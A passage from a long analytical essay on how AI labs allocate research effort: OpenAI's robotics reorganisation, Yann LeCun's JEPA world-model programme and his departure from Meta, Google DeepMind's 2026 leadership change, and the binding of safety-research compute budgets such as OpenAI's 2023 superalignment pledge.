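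Thirty trials on ten tasks are too few to establish that the two models are equally good, but the experiment gives each side of the argument some support. As OpenAI would expect, general pretraining supplied the understanding that specialised robot models often lack. One such model could put a Rubik's cube in a bowl but failed every time it had to put it behind the bowl. Yet specialised training in movement let a much smaller model match Astra at a seventeenth of the cost, so research on robot control still had a lot to offer.

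Astra's performance also depended on the software around it. In Pikus and colleagues' system, a separate vision model located the objects, depth cameras measured their positions and a controller carried out the movements. With another team's software, Astra's success rate on the real robot fell from 96.7% to 36.7%. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a separate experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. Better controls raised its success from five of ten attempts to all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

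The same article reports on a benchmark of simulated household and industrial tasks, released on 25 November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, up from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that robotics is benefiting quickly from work on the flagship model. But none of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine, and grasping was a persistent problem.

These results make OpenAI's explanation credible. General models now lead the public robot models at working out what a task requires, and often at completing it in simulation. They have not overtaken specialised methods in speed, cost or fine control of a hand. The tests also do not show how OpenAI's own approach, based on video models, would have performed with comparable compute. Infobae mentions reported operating losses of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, so the company had both a financial and a scientific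 reason to end a separate effort.

Moving into the main research organisation could give the robotics researchers better models and more chips. They presumably also have to compete in Chen and Pachocki's ranking, where a project on gripping a wet plate has to look as promising as one that improves the next Astra.

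## What counts as a dissenting programme: Meta's FAIR

OpenAI's robotics researchers could keep looking for better ways to control robots inside an organisation built around language models. Yann LeCun's research at Meta was harder to fit into such an organisation. As Meta's chief AI scientist and the first head of its research laboratory, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), he argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, while the company spent more and more on building them.

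### A test for dissent

A dissenting programme contradicts an assumption of the main bet. A project qualifies if achieving everything its supporters hope for would make the main bet look mistaken.

A method that complements scaling does not count as a dissenting programme. If Dion3, the optimiser from Langford's group, worked perfectly at every model size, labs would still train the same kind of model, but more cheaply.

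Work with a different goal also doesn't count as a dissenting programme. FAIR's Universal Model for Atoms simulates molecules and materials. According to Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026), the model identified many crystal forms of drug molecules without extra training data, which helps researchers understand how a pill dissolves. Even excellent results of this kind would not suggest that Meta was building its chatbot the wrong way.

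Early-stage work is easier to mistake for dissent, because it also has few results. A team might want to train the flagship model on tasks that take a month, and have no results yet because each attempt takes so long. That team is not dissenting, because its success would extend the lab's main approach. But a programme can be both early and dissenting, as LeCun's is.

A dissenting programme has more trouble finding a sponsor, because a manager responsible for the flagship would be funding evidence that his own plan is wrong. He may also have trouble interpreting that evidence. A model that learns from video and never predicts text has no perplexity on text, so he can't place it on the lab's scaling curve.

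The test's result depends on how one states the main bet, and leaders can later restate theirs to include an idea they once rejected. Tworek's continual learning would be one borderline case if it succeeded by changing a model's parameters, because OpenAI would have been wrong to expect so much from in-context learning but could keep its pretrained models. A main bet can also turn out to be mistaken even if its leaders decided reasonably given what they knew.

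### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun expects language models to become more useful wherever generating code can help, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, which cites Wired. But he says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He still called them a dead end at the RAISE conference in July 2026, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

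LeCun's main objection is that a language model learns to predict text, which captures only part of how the physical world behaves. Someone who pushes a glass towards the edge of a table expects it to fall without putting the thought into words. LeCun also thinks an intelligent system has to plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the one that serves its goal, whereas a language model produces one likely token after another. It also has no lasting memory, since it works within a fixed context window and learns nothing from new experience. If he is right, a larger model of the same kind would have the same faults.

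Developers have responded to all of these objections without giving up language models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* calls its July 2026 model a multimodal reasoning model, one that handles more than text and can try several approaches before it answers. Meta's Muse Wonder models, released in October 2026, have a feature called Active Memory that keeps important information across conversations and retrieves it later, according to Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder*.

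LeCun could reply that retrieving a note is different from learning a skill, and that writing out a plan is different from predicting what a robot's hand will do to a glass. But the case for starting again weakens with each objection that developers can meet by adding something to a language model.

### How the joint-embedding architecture works

LeCun wants to build on world models, systems that predict what will happen next, including the effects of their own actions. Video is harder to predict than text in one respect, because a language model can give a probability to each of its 100,000 or so tokens, but nobody can list every possible next frame. Some world models generate every pixel of a plausible next frame. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) object that this makes a model focus on unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field,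 when it only needs the path of a moving object.

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in a 2022 position paper. *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), a set of notes on the paper with the same title, outlines how it works:

1. The system takes two related inputs, such as a video with some parts missing and the complete video.
2. Two encoders, which are neural networks, turn each input into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it.
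3. A predictor estimates the second representation from the first.

Training then reduces the difference between the estimate and the actual representation. The system never has to turn that representation back into pixels or words. If several futures are possible, such as a ball rolling left or right, an extra variable can stand for the alternatives. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that changing this variable lets the model represent a set of compatible futures.

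V-JEPA 2, which FAIR released in June 2025, applies the method to video. It minimises this error:

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the video with patches removed, y is the complete video, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Δ gives the predictor the positions of the missing patches. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target numbers for those patches. The targets come from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose parameters slowly follow those of E.

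The slow copy helps to prevent collapse, in which the encoder turns every video into the same list of numbers, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. The copy usually works, but nobody fully understands why, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote. They call existing JEPA methods fragile. Their model replaces the copy with a penalty in the loss that is low only if the representations spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, so identical representations would incur a large penalty.

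To control a robot, FAIR froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor estimates how a given arm movement will change the representation of the scene. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the system uses the predictor to test many sequences of movements, looking for the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of that picture. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. LeCun (2023) describes reasoning and planning as "energy minimization", and in V-JEPA 2 the energy is the distance between the predicted result and the goal.

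### The results of 2025 and 2026

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. With a small classifier added, it named the right action in 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2, a test that depends on understanding motion. On a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, it scored 39.7, which was 44% better than the previous record. That test gives credit if the right action is among the model's five best guesses.

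Assran and colleagues also tested the robot version in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It moved the arm to within 4 cm of its target, and it could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. But for these tasks it needed pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and the team ran only ten trials of each task.

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and a single GPU can train it in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times as fast as world models built on a large pretrained vision model. In a task of pushing a block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than the closest earlier method's. All its tasks were simple simulations, such as moving a cube or finding the way between two rooms.

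These results support a narrow version of LeCun's hypothesis, that predicting representations is an efficient way to learn about motion and plan short movements. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a study which found that training video models to predict, rather than to reconstruct, makes their representations useful for choosing actions. The survey also describes a JEPA variant for uncertain futures, which researchers have so far tested only in theory and in toy experiments.

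His broader claim remains untested. No JEPA result shows that such a system could write a program or prove a theorem, or that language models will fail to learn what a JEPA learns about movement. GPT-6 Astra outperforms specialised robot models in simulation, which counts against the view that models of its kind cannot deal with physical objects, although Astra still fails often.

The same architecture can also count as dissent in one use but not in another. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model, and the combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. That was the best result for models with about 8 billion parameters. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes a robot model that uses V-JEPA's representations as a ready-made visual component. If JEPA ends up mainly as a component like this, it will have been a complementary method.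 It would make Meta's main bet look mistaken only if a system built around it reached human-level reasoning and planning while language models still fell short. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* notes that even LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, now presents world models partly as a complementary path.

FAIR did not test the broader claim anywhere near the scale of a flagship model. Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest encoder entirely on long, high-resolution clips would take about 60 GPU-years. Starting with short, low-resolution clips cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about 7 GPU-years, which a thousand chips could complete in under three days. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is more than a thousand times as many chip-days. This comparison is rough because the chips differ and experiments are left out.

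V-JEPA 2 also improved with scale, so LeCun's disagreement with Meta isn't about scaling in general. More data, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised the model's average on six tests by 4.0 points, to 88.2%. But training on clips longer than 64 frames brought no further gain, so more chips alone might not have made the programme competitive.

### From FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

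LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 as FAIR's founding director (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). In a later Financial Times interview, retold in Landymore's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, he said that he had started with a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche" and that money was clearly not going to be a problem. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told LeCun to develop a language model. LeCun agreed on condition that Meta release it openly and free of charge, and the result was Llama.

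In 2023 Meta set up a separate product group for generative AI, called GenAI. More than half of the first Llama paper's authors left the company within months of its publication. LeCun has had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since then, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This division of labour let him continue his own research but gave FAIR little influence over Meta's main AI effort. He says that FAIR had many new ideas the product teams should have used, and that the teams chose what was safe and proven instead.

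Llama 4 got a poor reception in April 2025. LeCun says the team "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. He also says that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. Zuckerberg gave a milder account on a podcast, saying that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on" and that he was prepared to rebuild the team, as Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.

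That same month, Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang for advice. Wang ran Scale AI, a company that labels data for training models. Two days after a 44-minute call, Wang sent a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was that Meta needed fewer, better people, and its second was that Meta should be willing to start from scratch.

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired Wang to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which was meant to consolidate the company's AI research and product development. LeCun had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. He now reported to Wang, who also ran TBD Lab, the group that builds Meta's frontier models.

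Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025. International Business Times UK's *Meta Slashes Metaverse Jobs and Names Ex-Trump Adviser Dina Powell McCormick President* (2026) reports that FAIR was among the groups that lost staff, although it is unclear how many of the 600 worked there. LeCun's departure became public in November. Earlier that year, several former employees had told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" because Meta put commercially focused teams first.

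Meta reorganised again in March 2026, creating an applied engineering organisation under Maher Saba, a vice president from its hardware division who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* says that a manager there can have up to 50 staff. One of its two teams builds tools, and the other handles tasks, data collection and evaluations. Together they form a "data engine" for Wang's models.

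Some reports took this as a demotion for Wang, because researchers who had worked under him now reported to other executives. Unnamed sources at Meta denied this to NDTV (*New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role*), saying the new organisation would strengthen the superintelligence work. Wang was still chief AI officer in October 2026, when he and Zuckerberg appeared together on the podcast. That fits the denial but doesn't show how much authority he had kept.

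NDTV also cites a New York Times report that Wang wanted to focus on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while Cox and Bosworth wanted products that used Facebook and Instagram data. Under either plan, Meta would keep building language models.

### Meta's models and FAIR in 2026

Meta postponed the release of its next model, code-named Avocado, from late 2025 to early 2026. The first Muse model appeared in April. In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. The version of Muse Wonder available through Meta's developer interface scored 52. Meta had not been considered a serious contender until a few months earlier, according to Digital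 Trends' *Meta goes toe-to-toe with the big boys as it launches Muse Wonder*.

Muse Wonder Full trailed Opus 5.5 and Astra on a test of medical questions in October, and rivals had newer models by the end of November. Still, Meta had gone from the failure of Llama 4 to second place on a respected index in about a year and a half, which it attributes to a 14-month overhaul of its AI work. The overhaul was also extremely expensive, and Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion of 2025. Wang recalls the chief financial officer, Susan Li, telling him several times that the model had to work and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". With that much at stake, Meta's leaders had little reason to welcome a chief scientist who publicly called the technology a dead end.

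FAIR still exists. In October 2026 it held a two-day summit on open-source AI for science, where it released a faster version of its model for atoms. It also announced that a project with a Paris hospital foundation and the University of Montreal would collect 25,000 hours of brain data instead of 15,000. Its mathematicians presented ATLAS, a library of more than 45,000 computer-checked definitions and results. This research is valuable, but its goal differs from that of the Muse models, so its success wouldn't count against them. FAIR may still be working on world models too, since a summit on science wouldn't necessarily cover all its work.

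Some of the people who did that work have left. Michael Rabbat, one of the V-JEPA 2 paper's two contact authors, became vice president of world models at AMI Labs, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The LeWorldModel paper lists five authors, none with a Meta affiliation. Meta Superintelligence Labs has a new vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to TechRadar's *Pour la nouvelle patronne de la recherche en IA chez Meta*, she will concentrate on safety, security and AI research, and is interested in agents that do economically valuable work.

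### LeCun as a witness and as an advocate

LeCun describes Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they believe only in language models. In his view, Meta put them in charge and made it "politically difficult" for him to stay. He also says that people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end.

The other reading is that Meta treated LeCun's programme generously. FAIR employed him for nearly twelve years, and 28 of the V-JEPA 2 paper's 29 authors worked there. LeCun himself says Zuckerberg liked the research on world models. Meta let FAIR publish the results and share the code, and a revised version of the paper came out in September 2025, three months after Wang's arrival. Meta's language models had fallen behind, and it could reasonably put its money into catching up.

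LeCun is a good source on his own situation, since he knew what Zuckerberg had asked him to build, whom he reported to and which of FAIR's ideas the product teams had turned down. He is a weaker source on Llama 4, because he had little to do with it, although others had reported the misleading benchmarks soon after the release. He told the Financial Times that Wang, his new boss, wasn't telling him what to do, and he apparently did not claim that Wang had cancelled his projects or cut his compute. His testimony shows that he lost influence, and perhaps some freedom to criticise the company's strategy, but it doesn't show that Meta starved the programme of resources. To establish that, one would need to know whether the V-JEPA team asked for a much larger training run and what answer it got.

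LeCun speaks as an advocate when he calls language models a dead end and says that a company that sticks to safe, proven methods falls behind. The claim about falling behind now looks doubtful in the short term, because Meta caught up using models that it says it built through a rigorous approach to scaling. Muse Wonder's scores are much weaker evidence on the dead-end claim, which concerns how far language models can eventually go.

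He also has a financial interest in being right, since AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to pursue the alternative. Before he left Meta, he said that world models might take about a decade to mature. In the interview about his departure, he said he expected early "baby" versions within a year and full-scale systems a few years later.

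## Scaling focus or product focus: Google DeepMind

Either a belief in scaling or pressure to sell products could explain why LeCun lost influence at Meta, because neither would have left much room for his research. The two motives are easier to tell apart at Google, because it has reorganised its AI research several times since 2023 and its executives have explained most of the changes in public.

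### What each motive predicts

A scaling-focused leader thinks scaling up the current method is the best route to better AI. A product-focused leader wants to release and sell models, whatever method produced them. Both want quick decisions and see little value in a five-year study unrelated to the flagship model. They differ when training the next large model and serving current customers require the same chips.

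| Question | Scaling focus | Product focus |
|---|---|---|
| Which work loses out? | New architectures and objectives; products that take chips from the next large run | Research without a route to a product; models that cost too much to serve |
| Who gets promoted? | People who have led large training runs | People who have brought models into products on time |
| Where does compute go? | The next main run and the experiments that prepare it | Serving customers, and small models that are cheap to run |
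| What happens if the flagship is late? | The lab gives it more compute | The lab releases a smaller model that customers already want |

A cut to exploratory research therefore isn't evidence that a leader favours scaling over products, or the reverse. The two motives also support each other, since sales pay for chips and a better flagship model attracts customers. Most leaders will have some of both, and only a conflict between the two shows which one they are willing to sacrifice.

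### From two laboratories to one

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for about $650 million. Jeff Dean, an engineer who had built much of Google's infrastructure, co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011. The two laboratories worked separately until ChatGPT's success caught Google off guard. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as its chief executive and Dean as its chief scientist, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Hassabis later said the merger was meant to combine the strengths of all the company's AI groups in one division. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called the division Google's "engine room".

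This aim fits both a scaling focus and a product focus. A single laboratory could train one large model on chips that Brain's credit system had divided among many researchers. It could also supply that model to Search, Gmail and other Google products.

The merged laboratory still worked on two continents. Love, Ghaffary and colleagues reported in Bloomberg in August 2026 that, according to people familiar with the matter, this complicated decisions and frustrated researchers on both sides. Before the merger, researchers needed approval only from their own laboratory. If projects afterwards needed approval from both London and California, the organisation had moved to the two-signature rule in Sah and Stiglitz's model, which rejects the most good projects. In that case, putting one person in charge would have been an improvement, whatever he thought about scaling.

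Google's next changes focused more on products. In October 2024 it moved the team behind its chatbot, the Gemini app, into Google DeepMind. Pichai, quoted in Android Authority's *Behind the scenes* (2024), said the move would improve feedback, get new models into the app faster and make post-training more efficient. Two months later he told staff that scaling the Gemini app for consumers would be "our biggest focus next year", according to Fortune (2024). He meant adding users rather than parameters and compute.

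In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional role of chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California to speed up "how we bring our world-leading models into our products", according to Pichai's memo (Reuters, 2025). In another passage, quoted by Semafor, Pichai wrote that he wanted products to evolve as quickly as the models.

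Google's researchers also seem to have become less free to publish. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Hassabis said in January 2026 that there was so much commercial pressure that some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". Hassabis called this a shame but understandable. His remark doesn't show what Google's rules are or which papers the company holds back. A laboratory that cared only about scaling would also want to hide its training methods from rivals.

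### The change of 5 August 2026

Gemini 3, released in November 2025, briefly put Google level with or ahead of its rivals, but by the following spring Google was behind again. In April 2026 Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who works on Gemini without a formal executive title, urged hundreds of employees at a meeting to move faster. Reuters' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* attributes this account to one unnamed person. Google then missed the planned June release of its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. That month Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's technical leaders, left for OpenAI.

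On 5 August, Hassabis stopped managing Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Dean left the same day with three other well-known researchers to found a start-up, Discovery Loop.

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) presents the change as a division of labour. Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence was close and that he wanted time to influence how it turned out. He would also spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he runs within Alphabet. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role, and that Google had to accelerate its work. He put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the app and developer teams, so one manager was now responsible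 for both research and products.

Neither memo gives the flagship's delay as a reason. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the moves by Hassabis and Dean were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

Reporters heard more about competition. Love and colleagues describe the change as an attempt to gain momentum by concentrating AI leadership in California, although Google told them that London remained an important hub. According to 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026), a Chinese summary, the Financial Times also reported that the centre of decision-making was moving from London to Silicon Valley, citing more than ten current and former employees. Reuters interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development and concluded that the reorganisation was part of an effort to build the best model. Two of the seven blamed Google's weakness in coding on a shortage of compute and on disagreements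 among Gemini's many project leaders. Google declined to comment on those claims.

The evidence on personal motives is weaker. An unnamed friend told the Financial Times that Hassabis was relieved and excited, partly because he did not have to move to the United States. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out among the leaders. The friend may have been protecting Hassabis, and the people who suspected a falling-out may have been guessing.

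Senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells computing power and AI services to other companies, reportedly welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they expected Gemini to become more product-oriented. This would be strong evidence of product focus, but the claim comes from one unnamed person. The same report says Kavukcuoglu had worked more directly with Cloud than Hassabis had. Some former colleagues had told Reuters that Hassabis often put science ahead of making money and opposed projects that could have brought in revenue. His allies at Google rejected that description.

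The change may also have been smaller than it looked. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that it didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu was already running Google DeepMind day to day. Five of Reuters' sources said he had overseen model development for more than a year, and Hassabis wrote in his memo that Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues had been in charge of Gemini for a while. Hassabis did give up formal authority. An Alphabet spokesperson said he would have few direct reports, and a Google spokesperson said Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. Hassabis can still recommend an unusual project, but he would presumably need Kavukcuoglu's agreement to give it chips.

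### Half scaling, half innovation

Hassabis gave his best-known description of the lab's priorities in the last 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, recorded just after the release of Gemini 3. According to the transcript on Versolexis, he said that effectively "50% of our effort is on scaling and 50% is on innovation". He expected to need both to reach artificial general intelligence.

When the interviewer asked why scaling hadn't hit a wall, Hassabis replied that returns were diminishing but still well worth the investment. He also argued that Google would gain an advantage if progress came to depend more on new ideas, because it had the broadest group of researchers. His statement about the equal split was therefore partly an argument for his own laboratory's strengths, and he introduced it as a way to think about the division rather than as a measurement. The Decoder's *Deepmind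 CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he repeated in April 2026 that scaling was delivering somewhat less than it had at the start.

"Effort" could mean people, money or compute, and an equal split of researchers could still leave new ideas with only a small part of the compute. The boundary between scaling and innovation is also unclear. A month after the podcast, Hassabis told an interviewer that scaling "also involves innovation" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). Even if half of all compute went to innovation, the laboratory's research could be diverse or concentrated. With five separate innovation paths receiving 10% of compute each, the Herfindahl index would be 0.30 and the effective number of paths about 3.3. If the innovation half went entirely to new ways to improve Gemini, all the compute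 would belong to the main bet and the effective number would be 1.

Much of the innovation Hassabis had in mind was probably meant to improve models like Gemini. He told Kantrowitz that artificial general intelligence might need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. But he was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of the final system, and he rejected LeCun's view that they were a dead end. So when Hassabis stepped back, Google lost a manager who wanted more than scaling but still supported its focus on large models.

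Kavukcuoglu doesn't appear to have given a comparable figure since he took over. In a November interview with the Financial Times, he called being at the frontier "priority zero" and said general intelligence was still the guiding ambition (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). A laboratory could pursue that priority whether innovation's share was 50% or 5%.

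### Learning from experience, science and side projects

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which mastered Go. AlphaGo first learned from human games, while AlphaZero started from the rules and learned only by playing against itself. On the podcast, Hassabis compared today's foundation models to AlphaGo, because they start from the human knowledge on the internet. The next step would be a system that discovers knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did, but he thought it sensible to take the easier step first.

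Sutton had warned that researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. A self-taught system built on top of Gemini would extend Google's main programme, whereas one that succeeded without Gemini's human data would challenge that programme by showing that the pretraining was unnecessary.

Silver left to found Ineffable Intelligence in early 2026, months before the August change, so that change can't have caused his departure. Google was also still pursuing learning from experience. At the end of 2025 Hassabis described an experiment that placed SIMA, an agent that acts in virtual worlds, inside worlds created by another model, Genie. Genie could in principle keep generating new tasks for SIMA to learn from. But SIMA uses Gemini to interpret instructions, so this version of the research depends on Google's main model.

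Google has also lost people from its scientific work. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, announced in June that he was joining Anthropic. Anthropic mainly develops a general language model, so his move doesn't look like a protest against such models. Asked about the departures of Jumper and Shazeer, Hassabis said that Google won its share of the competition for researchers and still had the widest range of them, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们* (2026).

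Isomorphic Labs may even benefit from the reorganisation, since Hassabis now has more time for it. It is a separate company spun out of DeepMind, so its projects don't need Kavukcuoglu's approval, unlike research inside Google DeepMind. This gives drug discovery a committed sponsor but doesn't help someone with a new idea for training general models. AlphaFold used Transformers adapted to one scientific problem, and its success didn't imply that Google was building Gemini the wrong way.

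The research most exposed to the August change was lesser-known work not directly related to training Gemini. Three people told Reuters that staff under some of the departing leaders had been given unusual freedom to do such work. Those leaders included Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's development with Shazeer. Google did not immediately say what would happen to the teams or their projects. Some projects may have continued under other managers, but they had lost the leaders who sponsored them.

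### Gemini since August

Google released four Gemini models in the autumn, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, for uses ranging from quick answers to advanced research. Mathur reports that they helped restore Google's standing against OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu singled out Neon for its balance of performance and cost. By late November, Neon had nearly matched OpenAI's best model on one index.

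The dates don't support crediting the reorganisation with Gemini 4's progress. Hassabis's memo of 5 August already praised that progress. On 24 September, 50 days after the reorganisation, Kavukcuoglu said that the model's base training was complete and that his team was improving its performance and reliability, according to DonanımHaber's *Google’ın Türk yapay zeka lideri açıkladı*. Given how long a frontier model takes to prepare and pretrain, Google must have made most of the important decisions before August.

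The new structure could still have helped with post-training, which continued after September. For example, giving one person the final say might have ended arguments about how much work to put into coding. But it would be hard to separate the effect of Kavukcuoglu's new title from that of the authority he already had over Gemini. He attributes the recent leap to AI models that help develop their successors. In July, before the change, Alphabet had also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion.

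A fairer test of the new arrangement would be a model that Google plans, pretrains and releases entirely under it. A single success would still be weak evidence that the arrangement helped, because Gemini 3 caught up with its rivals under the old arrangement.

### Which motive fits better

Google's promotions mostly point to a product focus. Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect to bring models into products, and Kavukcuoglu became head of the laboratory 14 months later. Brin, who works closely with him, said in June 2026 that he "organises the groups and has them deliver stuff", as Love and colleagues report. But Kavukcuoglu also founded DeepMind's deep learning team and led work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. This research experience suggests that Google wanted more than someone to sell products.

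Google's handling of its late flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, also looks like a product decision. Kavukcuoglu said the company had taken a step back from the model and put more weight on its Flash models, which are smaller and faster. In May, Google's leaders had already been promoting Gemini's low cost rather than claiming it was the most capable model. Both facts match the predictions for product focus in the table above. A scaling-focused leader might have made the same choice, though, if 3.5 Pro was disappointing and giving up on it freed chips for Gemini 4.

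There is less evidence on compute. One of Reuters' sources said that Cloud leaders expected Kavukcuoglu to ease their disputes with Google DeepMind over TPUs. He could do that by giving Cloud more TPUs, which would help customers but leave a smaller share for research, or by settling disputes faster, which might not change the shares. Pichai has promised more capacity for both training and products, and Hassabis had already said in January that the company had to balance the two.

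According to one person, Brin pushed resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help. In June, Hassabis doubted that models would reach general intelligence by improving themselves through text and code alone, because he thinks intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world. Google's leaders therefore seem to have differed in their scientific expectations as well as their attitudes to selling. However, better coding agents are also among the most profitable AI products, so a product-focused company would have backed much of the same work.

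The evidence from October 2024 to the summer of 2026 fits product focus moderately better than a belief in scaling. This conclusion rests on Pichai's own explanations for moving the app team, making the app's growth a priority and promoting Kavukcuoglu, and on the company's emphasis on cheaper models. The case is weaker for the August change. Google's official reasons are about Hassabis's role, the claims about a more commercial Gemini come mostly from unnamed people, and a leader focused on either products or scaling could have put one person in charge to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

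## Protected budgets: safety research

The Google DeepMind teams whose leaders left in August 2026 depended on new managers for compute and staff. A protected budget would reduce this dependence, because the lab promises certain resources to a line of research in advance and later managers may not move them elsewhere.

Safety research needs a protected budget because a manager with a deadline can postpone it without anyone outside the lab noticing. It often does nothing for a flagship model's test scores. Most of it would, if it succeeded, make the lab's main models safer rather than show that building them was a mistake, so it isn't a dissenting programme.

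### What makes a budget binding

If a lab promises safety researchers 20% of its compute, it has to state what the 20% is a share of. To measure that share, it needs a rule for which jobs count as safety research. Someone outside the chain of command has to check the result, because executives have little reason to report a shortfall they caused. Finally, a shortfall has to have consequences for the company, or managers will take the compute back whenever the flagship model is late.

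Under a binding version, the lab might promise safety researchers 20% of the chip-hours it uses for research each quarter. The lab would log every job, and a committee of its board would check the log. If the lab used 1,000 units of research compute in a quarter and safety researchers got only 120, it would have to give them the missing 80 before starting its next frontier run.

A protected compute budget can waste compute. A small safety team may have no good use for its full share while another team needs chips for a promising experiment. A lab therefore has reason to commit to a protected budget only where it expects to make poor decisions later, for example because a deadline makes everyone undervalue work whose benefits are several years away.

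### What OpenAI promised in 2023

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to get AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Their method required a large budget because they planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

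OpenAI worded the promise in two ways in its announcement. At the start, it introduced the Superalignment team and then dedicated 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it dedicated the 20%, spread over four years, to solving the problem, to which it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, OpenAI could count work done outside the Superalignment team toward the 20%.

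The base was also unclear, because "secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had ordered for later years. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a larger amount.

The announcement also didn't say how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never explained this to the team (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The promise might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

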